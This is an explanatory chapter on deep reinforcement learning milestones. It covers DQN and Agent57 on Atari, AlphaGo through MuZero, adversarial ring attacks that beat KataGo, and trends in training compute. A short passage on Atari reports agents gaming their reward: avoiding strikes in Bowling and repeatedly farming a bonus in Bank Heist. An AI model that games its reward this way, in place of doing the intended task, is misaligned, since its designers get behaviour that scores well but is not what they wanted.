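| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games. In Seaquest, fixed targets helped more, and the two together did far better than either alone. Neither technique was much use without a deep network (last column). The comparison may overstate the full system's advantage somewhat, because the researchers had chosen its settings by trying them on three of these games and two others. But they tried three learning rates for every version, and gaps as wide as those in Breakout leave little doubt that the techniques helped.

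### Results on 49 games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested the first version on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That version used replay but not the separate copy for targets. It beat an expert human player at Breakout (168 points to 31), Enduro and Pong, but was far behind at Seaquest (1,705 to 28,010), Q*bert and Space Invaders, three games that require longer plans.

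The 2015 paper covered 49 games, with the same design and settings throughout but a separately trained network for each game. It reported scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

DQN scored above 75% on 29 games, which the researchers counted as human level. It did best at Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall, where the ball knocks out many bricks by itself.

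The 20 games below the threshold included Ms. Pac-Man, Asteroids, Bowling and Seaquest. The worst results came from Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar.

The tester had about two hours to practise each game and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes, with the sound off. DQN trained for about 38 days of playing time per game, roughly 450 times as long as the tester's practice.

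### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated DQN

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth and must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach the first key, which earns the first points. Until then every reward is 0, so Q-learning cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones, and the program can reach the key only by acting at random. If reaching it took 20 decisions, each with a one-in-three chance of being right, a random attempt would succeed about once in 3.5 billion tries. DQN made about 50 million decisions in its entire training, and the real game can require hundreds of actions before the first reward.

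People already know what ladders, keys and skulls are for, so they don't start from random actions. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) partly compensated for the network's lack of this knowledge by starting training games from points that human players had reached. This substantially improved play in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which suggests that the network could learn from rewards in these games once it found them.

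### Agent57

Later programs improved on DQN in several ways. One was to correct the overestimation caused by the "max" in the target. Suppose two actions are both worth 5 and the network rates them at 4.5 and 5.5. The errors cancel on average, but the target uses 5.5, so the estimates drift upwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that this was common and severe on Atari games. It reduced the problem by choosing the best action with the current network and taking that action's value from the older copy. But the two networks are closely related, so they tend to share errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) showed in *Deep Double Q-learning* that some overestimation remained, and did better on 47 of 57 games by training two separate value functions.

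By 2019 the best programs beat the human baseline on 51 or 52 of a standard set of 57 games, but often learned almost nothing on the rest. DeepMind's Agent57 was the first to beat the baseline on all 57. Badia, Piot and colleagues (*Agent57*, 2020) built it to handle rewards that are hard to find and rewards that come long after the actions that earned them.

For hard-to-find rewards, the program pays itself a bonus for novelty:

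total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar within one game, and is up to five times as large for situations that are still new after all the training so far. A high β makes the program explore, while at 0 it plays only for points. These aims can conflict. In a test room where picking up a coin ended the game, going straight to the coin was the best way to collect points, but the program had to avoid it to explore the rest of the room. A single network had trouble learning both, so Agent57 uses separate networks for the two kinds of reward.

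Delayed rewards make Skiing hard, because the player learns the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run. At 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.01% of its value with DQN's discount of 0.99, and 91% with a discount of 0.9999. But using 0.9999 in every game made learning very unstable. Agent57 therefore trains 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and discount, and more often uses those that have recently scored best, so the mixture can differ between games and change during training.

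| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Median normalised score | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |

MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plans ahead, had a higher median score than Agent57 but did no better than random play at Venture. Agent57's figures slightly overstate its performance because they use the best average score at any point in training.

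Agent57 also needed a lot of play to pass the human baseline. It did so on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of playing time. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years, though many copies of the game ran at once. The human baseline in Skiing is unusually strong, more than 90% of the way from random play to a perfect score.

### How good was the human baseline?

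In most games the baseline is much weaker. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the world records for 58 games on the usual scale, and the median record was about 4,400%. They then measured their own program, an improved descendant of DQN, against the records instead of the tester. Its median score was 3.1% of the record level, and it beat the record in only four games.

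Some of the failures came from the way DQN and its successors count rewards. In Bowling, a strike and a single knocked-down pin both count as +1, so the program learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, the program found a bonus that reappeared with each change of level, and collected it repeatedly until time ran out.

The rules of the test also affect the scores. An Atari game always responds in the same way to the same actions, so a program can do well by memorising a sequence of actions. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that researchers were testing their programs in increasingly different ways, and recommended a common standard in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the program chose. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, a leading program, under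 these stricter rules, its median score fell from 4.2% of the record level to 2.6%.

The objection to the word "superhuman" is sound, because DQN and Agent57 beat only one professional tester, who had two hours' practice at each game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) renewed the objection after Agent57, whose median of 1,933% is still less than half the median record. But records are a harsh standard, since they are the best single games, some of them hours long, of dedicated players, while programs report averages.

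### Learning from two hours of play

Researchers have since sharply reduced the amount of play needed for training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a program that reached the human baseline with about a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed, though that was still months of playing time.

A stricter test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) puts this at about two hours of play, the same as the tester's practice. Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 26. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) gives the scores of its own program, BBF, and an earlier one, EfficientZero:

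| Game | Human | EfficientZero | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 31 | 414 | 371 |
| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 83,940 | 58,432 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 25,558 | 3,946 |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 13,871 | 24,460 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 809 | 1,173 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 149 | 245 |

BBF beat the tester in 12 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero did so in 14, so the BBF paper's subtitle, "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency", is true of some games but far from true of others. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported that an improved BBF scored 1,205 at Alien and 292 at Amidar, each still about a sixth of the human score.

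DQN needed a new network, trained from scratch, for each game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained one model on all 26 games under the same limit and scored 110.4% of the human baseline overall. Separate models, trained with an earlier method, scored 114.2% but used twice as much memory.

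## Superhuman play in Go and chess

DQN chose each action with one pass through its network and never looked ahead. In chess and Go, a move that seems good may have a single reply that refutes it, so strong programs search through possible continuations. IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs remained at amateur level until DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with deep networks. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

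### Why chess methods failed in Go

Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, which follows moves and replies to a certain depth, scores the resulting positions, and assumes that each player will choose the best move available. The search saves time by skipping moves that cannot affect the program's choice. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game even, and the first reply it examines to a second move would capture its queen. It can then reject the second move without examining the other replies.

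In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from in chess and 250 in Go (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million continuations in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go games are also longer, at about 150 moves compared with 80 in chess.

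No program can search to the end of a chess game either, so chess programs stop early and score the position with a formula that adds up features such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns. Nobody found a formula that worked well for Go, where all the stones are alike and a group's survival can depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), programs had to learn how to score Go positions because no scientist could write down how to do it.

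### Monte Carlo tree search

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can judge a position with rollouts, as in backgammon, playing the game to the end with quick, partly random moves for both sides. But rollouts alone produced only weak amateur play in Go.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, concentrates the effort on promising moves. The program builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one, and repeats four steps thousands of times:

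1. **Selection:** starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each position until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Expansion:** add the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation:** estimate who will win from there, for instance with a rollout.
4. **Backup:** include this estimate in the average result of every move along the path.

Each repetition is called a simulation. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most often. This is safer than playing the move with the best average result, which may come from a few lucky simulations. Programs of this type had reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo.

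The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. AlphaGo follows the move with the highest total:

total = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. N is the number of visits to the move, and P is its prior probability, which a network assigns before any search. The constant c sets how much the program explores and was 5 in AlphaGo's first professional match.

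Suppose a position has three moves and 100 visits so far, so the square root is 10:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 70 | 30/71 = 0.42 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25 | 15/26 = 0.58 | 0.68 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.10 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.53 |

The program follows B, although A has the better average, because B has had few visits relative to its prior. Suppose this simulation reaches a nearly lost position with a value of −0.94. B's average falls to 0.06 and its total to 0.618. A's total rises slightly to 0.625 because the combined number of visits to all moves has grown, so the next simulation follows A. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the choice comes to depend on the average results.

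### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network supplied the prior probabilities. It was a 13-layer convolutional network that treated the board as a 19-by-19 image. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server. It predicted the human player's move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

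They then improved a copy of this network through self-play, which TD-Gammon had used for backgammon. The copy played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made each move it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This also penalises good moves in lost games, but good moves occur more often in wins, so they become more probable over many games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

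The value network estimated which player would win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the outcomes, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a game of 200 moves contains far fewer than 200 independent examples. The team then had the improved policy network play over 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. This almost eliminated the overfitting, with a training error of 0.226 and a test error of 0.234.

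AlphaGo's search evaluated a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. If the network gave 0.4 and the rollout ended in a loss, which counted as −1, the value was −0.3. The rollouts used a much simpler policy than the policy network. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of the network's 3 milliseconds.

Speed mattered for the policy network too. Averaging a larger version's predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0%, but took eight times as long. Using the averaged predictions in the search reduced the program's win rate against the standard AlphaGo from 55% to 5%.

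The self-play policy network was the stronger player, but the search worked better with priors from the original network, which was trained on human games. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to favour a single best move. The search needs several candidates to compare. Games played by the self-play network were better training data for the value network.

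### Tests of each part alone

Silver and colleagues measured the contribution of each part in a tournament with five seconds per move. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning 79% of games:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
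| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program | 1,929 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, even though the search could still take its priors from a simple set of patterns. Removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network, AlphaGo's main novelty, by only 474. The value network and the rollouts complemented each other because the network approximated the results of strong play, while a rollout scored a real ending reached by weak play.

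### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, while running on a network of machines with 176 GPUs. It won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players", but the match could not establish this because Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional and the ranks go up to 9.

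The match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 was a much better test, because Lee had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo beat him 4–1. By then AlphaGo had larger networks, and its value network had trained on games played by the whole program instead of the policy network alone. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, recalls that commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the move changed how people play Go.

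Later results removed the doubt that five games had left about the size of AlphaGo's lead. In January 2017, an improved version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning all 60. Later that year, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

### AlphaGo Zero

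AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program also did without rollouts and hand-made inputs, such as a check for a common capturing sequence. One residual network replaced the separate policy and value networks. It took the arrangement of stones in the current and recent positions as input and produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner.

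The main advance was to train the network on the results of the program's own search. The move the program chooses after searching ahead is usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero therefore ran 1,600 simulations before each move of a self-play game and recorded how often the search tried each possible move. Training moved the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits, and its estimate of who would win towards the actual result.

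Suppose the network gives three moves prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The training targets are then 25%, 70% and 5%. For each position, the program reduces this error:

error = (winner − estimated value)² − sum of (target × logarithm of the network's probability)

In the example, the second part of the error falls from 1.09 with the network's original probabilities to 0.75 if its probabilities match the targets. The next search then starts with better priors, examines better moves, and produces better targets. The cycle doesn't rely only on the network's own estimates, because the rules determine who won each game.

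Go has no dice to vary the self-play games, as backgammon had for TD-Gammon, so AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the prior probability of each move. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48. By then it had rediscovered many standard corner sequences, and it later came to prefer some that people had not known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

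Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. Human games are not necessary, and imitating them alone produces a weaker player. Whether they do harm as a starting point is less clear. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, 89–11. But Master also used hand-made inputs and rollouts, so the result does not isolate the effect of human games.

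The program still relied on some human knowledge. It had the exact rules, and its designers knew that the board was a grid and that rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game. They also tuned the search settings. Part of the improvement came from the network's design. In a separate test on fixed data, residual connections added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about another 600.

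### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Chess suits convolutional networks less well than Go, because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns move differently depending on where they stand. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, is even more complicated, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to all three games. Their program, AlphaZero, no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, and it allowed for draws. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights.

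AlphaZero played 100 games in each against a leading program:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish used alpha-beta search and evaluated each position with a hand-made formula, which was fast but crude. AlphaZero's neural network was far slower but better at selecting which positions to examine.

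AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 chips to generate the training games. Generating them on a single chip would have taken more than two years.

The conditions of the chess match may have favoured AlphaZero. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, though it examined over four billion positions in that minute. These limits seem unlikely to fully explain why Stockfish lost 28 games and won none, but they make AlphaZero's margin uncertain.

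Programs that use alpha-beta search have since regained the lead by adopting neural networks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess program and notes that it now uses a network to help evaluate positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in April 2026 as 3,652, compared with 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. AlphaZero therefore made its lasting contribution to chess more by showing that a program could learn to judge positions from self-play than by its search method.

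### MuZero and learned rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. In many practical problems, nobody can supply such rules. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), used a network for all three tasks instead.

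One part of MuZero's network first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and any reward. A third part takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value. The search can then try out sequences of moves using only the network.

Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five moves of a real game. The hidden state only has to contain what the network needs to predict rewards, good moves and winners. It doesn't have to describe the board, so the program can ignore details that don't help with those predictions.

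MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model remained effective in ten-second searches, about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari games, performance stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations, probably because the model was less accurate for those games.

MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves, so it could search without being given the rules. Outside the search, the game software still supplied the legal moves in the current position and determined the winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues' statement that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules is therefore true only inside the search.

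### How much does search add?

AlphaGo Zero's training moved much of what the search discovered into the network, but far from all of it:

| Program | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015, one machine | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 3,055 | 5,185 |

The ratings come from two tournaments, but they seem comparable because the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui has almost the same rating in both. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was therefore stronger than the 2015 single-machine AlphaGo with search. It was still rated 684 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol, so superhuman play depended on search at that stage.

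Chess networks have since become strong without searching through future moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 15 billion move evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports similar strength for a Leela Chess Zero network that chooses each move in a single pass.

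These networks still depend on search for their skill, because programs that search produced their training data. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that a better training method let such a network solve chess puzzles about as well as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. However, a full game gives more opportunities for a serious mistake than a puzzle, which has one clear solution. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) concludes that a network can approximate Stockfish's search remarkably well but not perfectly.

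### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Deep reinforcement learning also reached professional level in two video games where players act at the same time and cannot see everything their opponents do. DeepMind's AlphaStar won its first ten games of StarCraft II against two professionals, in matches announced in January 2019. In those games it could view all the visible areas of the map at once, although Hsu credits it with beating top players without the advantage of seeing the whole map. A version that had to move a camera, as people do, lost its exhibition game. OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), beat the world champion team OG 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so OG could not use much of what it knew. Two games are also too few to measure the difference in strength.

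### Strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

A program that learns by playing itself may never face some kinds of opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses of this kind in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much like AlphaZero.

Researchers trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

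The first adversary exploited the scoring rules for computer Go by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the corrected program. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

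| Simulations per move by KataGo | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but that is enough to establish that the attack still works against very deep search. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

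Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The same adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. People can also use the strategy. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

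### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained on many more such positions, and tried two of their own. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. New adversaries still beat the defended programs:

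| Defence | New adversary | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | rings, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | rings, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

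In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture, and a group that seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

The defences helped. The adversaries won less often when the defended programs searched more, and some attacks took more compute to train. But the programs learned to handle only particular rings. Adversaries could defeat them again by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a person.

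Tseng and colleagues' other defence tested whether convolutional layers caused the weakness, since their units process small areas and might fail to recognise a large ring. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot rarely exploits it, so training does little to correct it. Tesauro had noted a similar danger in games without dice.

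### Superhuman against whom?

KataGo is clearly superhuman by the usual standard. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it needs only 64 simulations per move to play better than any person. Yet the ring adversary, which beats KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to the professionals that KataGo beats.

An Elo rating cannot represent such a circle because it gives each player a single number and assumes that the higher-rated player usually wins. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 therefore reflects its results against the programs in its tournament, not its worst possible result. Similarly, a 60–0 record against professionals who were trying to play good Go does not show a program's worst possible result.

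These Go programs are strong, and nobody has found a way to beat them consistently by playing good Go. They are superhuman in the sense that they play better than people in ordinary games. But people who know how the programs misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones can beat one that would otherwise defeat every professional. They can explain the defence to a beginner in a few minutes, while KataGo has trained on many such positions without learning it reliably.

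## How much computing power, data and better methods contributed

In 2022 Karpathy, one of the two people tested to get the human score on ImageNet, rebuilt the 1989 zip-code network to see what 33 years of research had changed. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and his copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added newer methods one at a time and finally gave the network more data.

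The original digits are probably lost. Karpathy replaced them with MNIST digits, which he shrank to 16 by 16 pixels, and drew 7,291 at random for training and 2,007 for testing. His copy of the old design misread 4.09% of the test digits instead of 5.0%, so 4.09% is the right starting point for judging his changes. In this table, each "plus" row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Network | Training digits | Test error |
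|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| plus a softmax output | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| plus Adam, a form of gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| plus random shifts of up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| plus dropout and rectified linear units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 design, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the changes, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Most of the gain from better methods came from shifting the training digits and from dropout, both of which reduce overfitting. Rectified linear units did little by themselves. LeCun's group was already distorting its training digits by 1998, so shifting them was hardly new in the 2000s. The better methods also needed more computation. Karpathy raised the number of passes through the data from 23 to 80, which would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve.

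The gains from better methods and more data can't simply be added. Better methods alone left 39% of the errors, and more data alone left 67%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 26%, a test error of 1.07%. The actual error was 1.25%, probably because shifted copies already provide some of the benefit of extra digits. The figures are also a little optimistic, because Karpathy judged each change by its test error, and the gap between 1.59% and 1.25% is only about seven digits.

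Karpathy thought that further gains would need a larger network, and that in 1989 he would soon have run out of computing power. Some later inventions, such as residual connections, only help large networks. Modern hardware also needs a large network to be useful. A powerful graphics processor trained his copy more slowly than the laptop did, because a tiny network processing one digit at a time gave it too little work to do in parallel.

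### Compute, data and delay for each milestone

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known systems, either by counting the operations needed for each example or by multiplying chip speed by training time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has since extended the paper's database to more than 3,500 models.

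The compute figures below come from Epoch AI. The last column shows how many years passed between the first publication of one main ingredient and the result.

| Milestone | Operations in training | Training data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron, 1957 | 7 × 10⁵ | no figure | 0 years |
| Backpropagation experiments, 1986 | 7 × 10⁸ | 100 facts about two families | 16 years (reverse mode, 1970) |
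| Zip-code digits, 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 7,291 digits | 9 years (neocognitron, 1980) |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | about 300,000 games against itself | 4 years (TD(λ), 1988) |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 60,000 digits | 9 years (zip-code network, 1989) |
| Traffic signs, 2011 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 39,000 pictures | 22 years (zip-code network, 1989) |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 million photographs | 23 years (zip-code network, 1989) |
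| DQN, 2015 | no estimate (2.8 × 10¹⁵ for the 2013 version) | about 50 million decisions per game | 26 years (Q-learning, 1989) |
| 152-layer residual network, 2015 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 million photographs | 0 years (residual connections, 2015) |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 28 million human positions, over 30 million games against itself | 9 years (Monte Carlo tree search, 2006) |

The delays depend heavily on which earlier work they are measured from. TD-Gammon's delay becomes 33 years if measured from Samuel's checkers program, and AlexNet's falls to a few months if measured from dropout.

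The compute estimates are also rough. Epoch AI considers its best ones accurate to within a factor of 3, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. The figure for the 1989 network looks too high. According to Karpathy, reading one digit took about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, and training on a digit takes about three times as many operations as reading it. The network was shown digits 167,693 times over 23 passes through its data, which comes to about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Epoch AI's figure is 23 times as large, so someone may have counted the passes twice.

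The discrepancy is bigger for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's table gives it 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, but elsewhere Epoch AI lists it among the first models above 10²³, which is more than 150 times as many.

According to Sevilla and colleagues, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Over ten years, compute grows about 50-fold at the older rate and about a million-fold at the newer one. Sevilla and colleagues also describe a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, but they are not confident that this group is distinct.

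Faster hardware explains most of the increase in training computation up to AlexNet. By the lower estimate for the 1989 network, AlexNet needed about 7 million times as many operations, yet its training took only about twice as long, on two graphics cards. At the speed of the 1989 run, training AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years. After 2015, companies also began to spend far more. Epoch AI counts 5,064 chips used to train AlphaZero, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million.

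Even so, the milestones did not arrive in order of how much compute they used. TD-Gammon came six years before LeNet-5 but used about six times as much. The networks that outperformed people at recognizing traffic signs used about a 500th as much as AlexNet, and the 2013 version of DQN used less than a hundredth as much as AlexNet. Compute alone is therefore not enough to predict which task a network will master next.

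People had to label every photograph and digit used to train perception networks, so a larger training set meant more human work. Game programs produced their own examples by playing, so more computing power also gave them more data.

### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much computing they save. They choose a level of performance and compare how many operations it took to reach it in different years. If one network needed 1,000 units of compute to reach that level and a newer design needs 250, the methods have become four times as efficient.

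Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this idea to image recognition in 2020, mostly by rerunning published networks. They found that reaching AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed halved about every 15 months. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have been only about 11 times faster after the same period.

The result depends on the chosen level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how quickly the compute needed for various levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet had fallen:

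| Top-1 accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The last figure is probably an accident, because only recent networks had reached 88% and the estimate is therefore based on few networks over a short time. But even near AlexNet's level of accuracy, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 63%, the compute needed halved about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown had found. The estimates evidently depend heavily on the choice of networks and statistical method.

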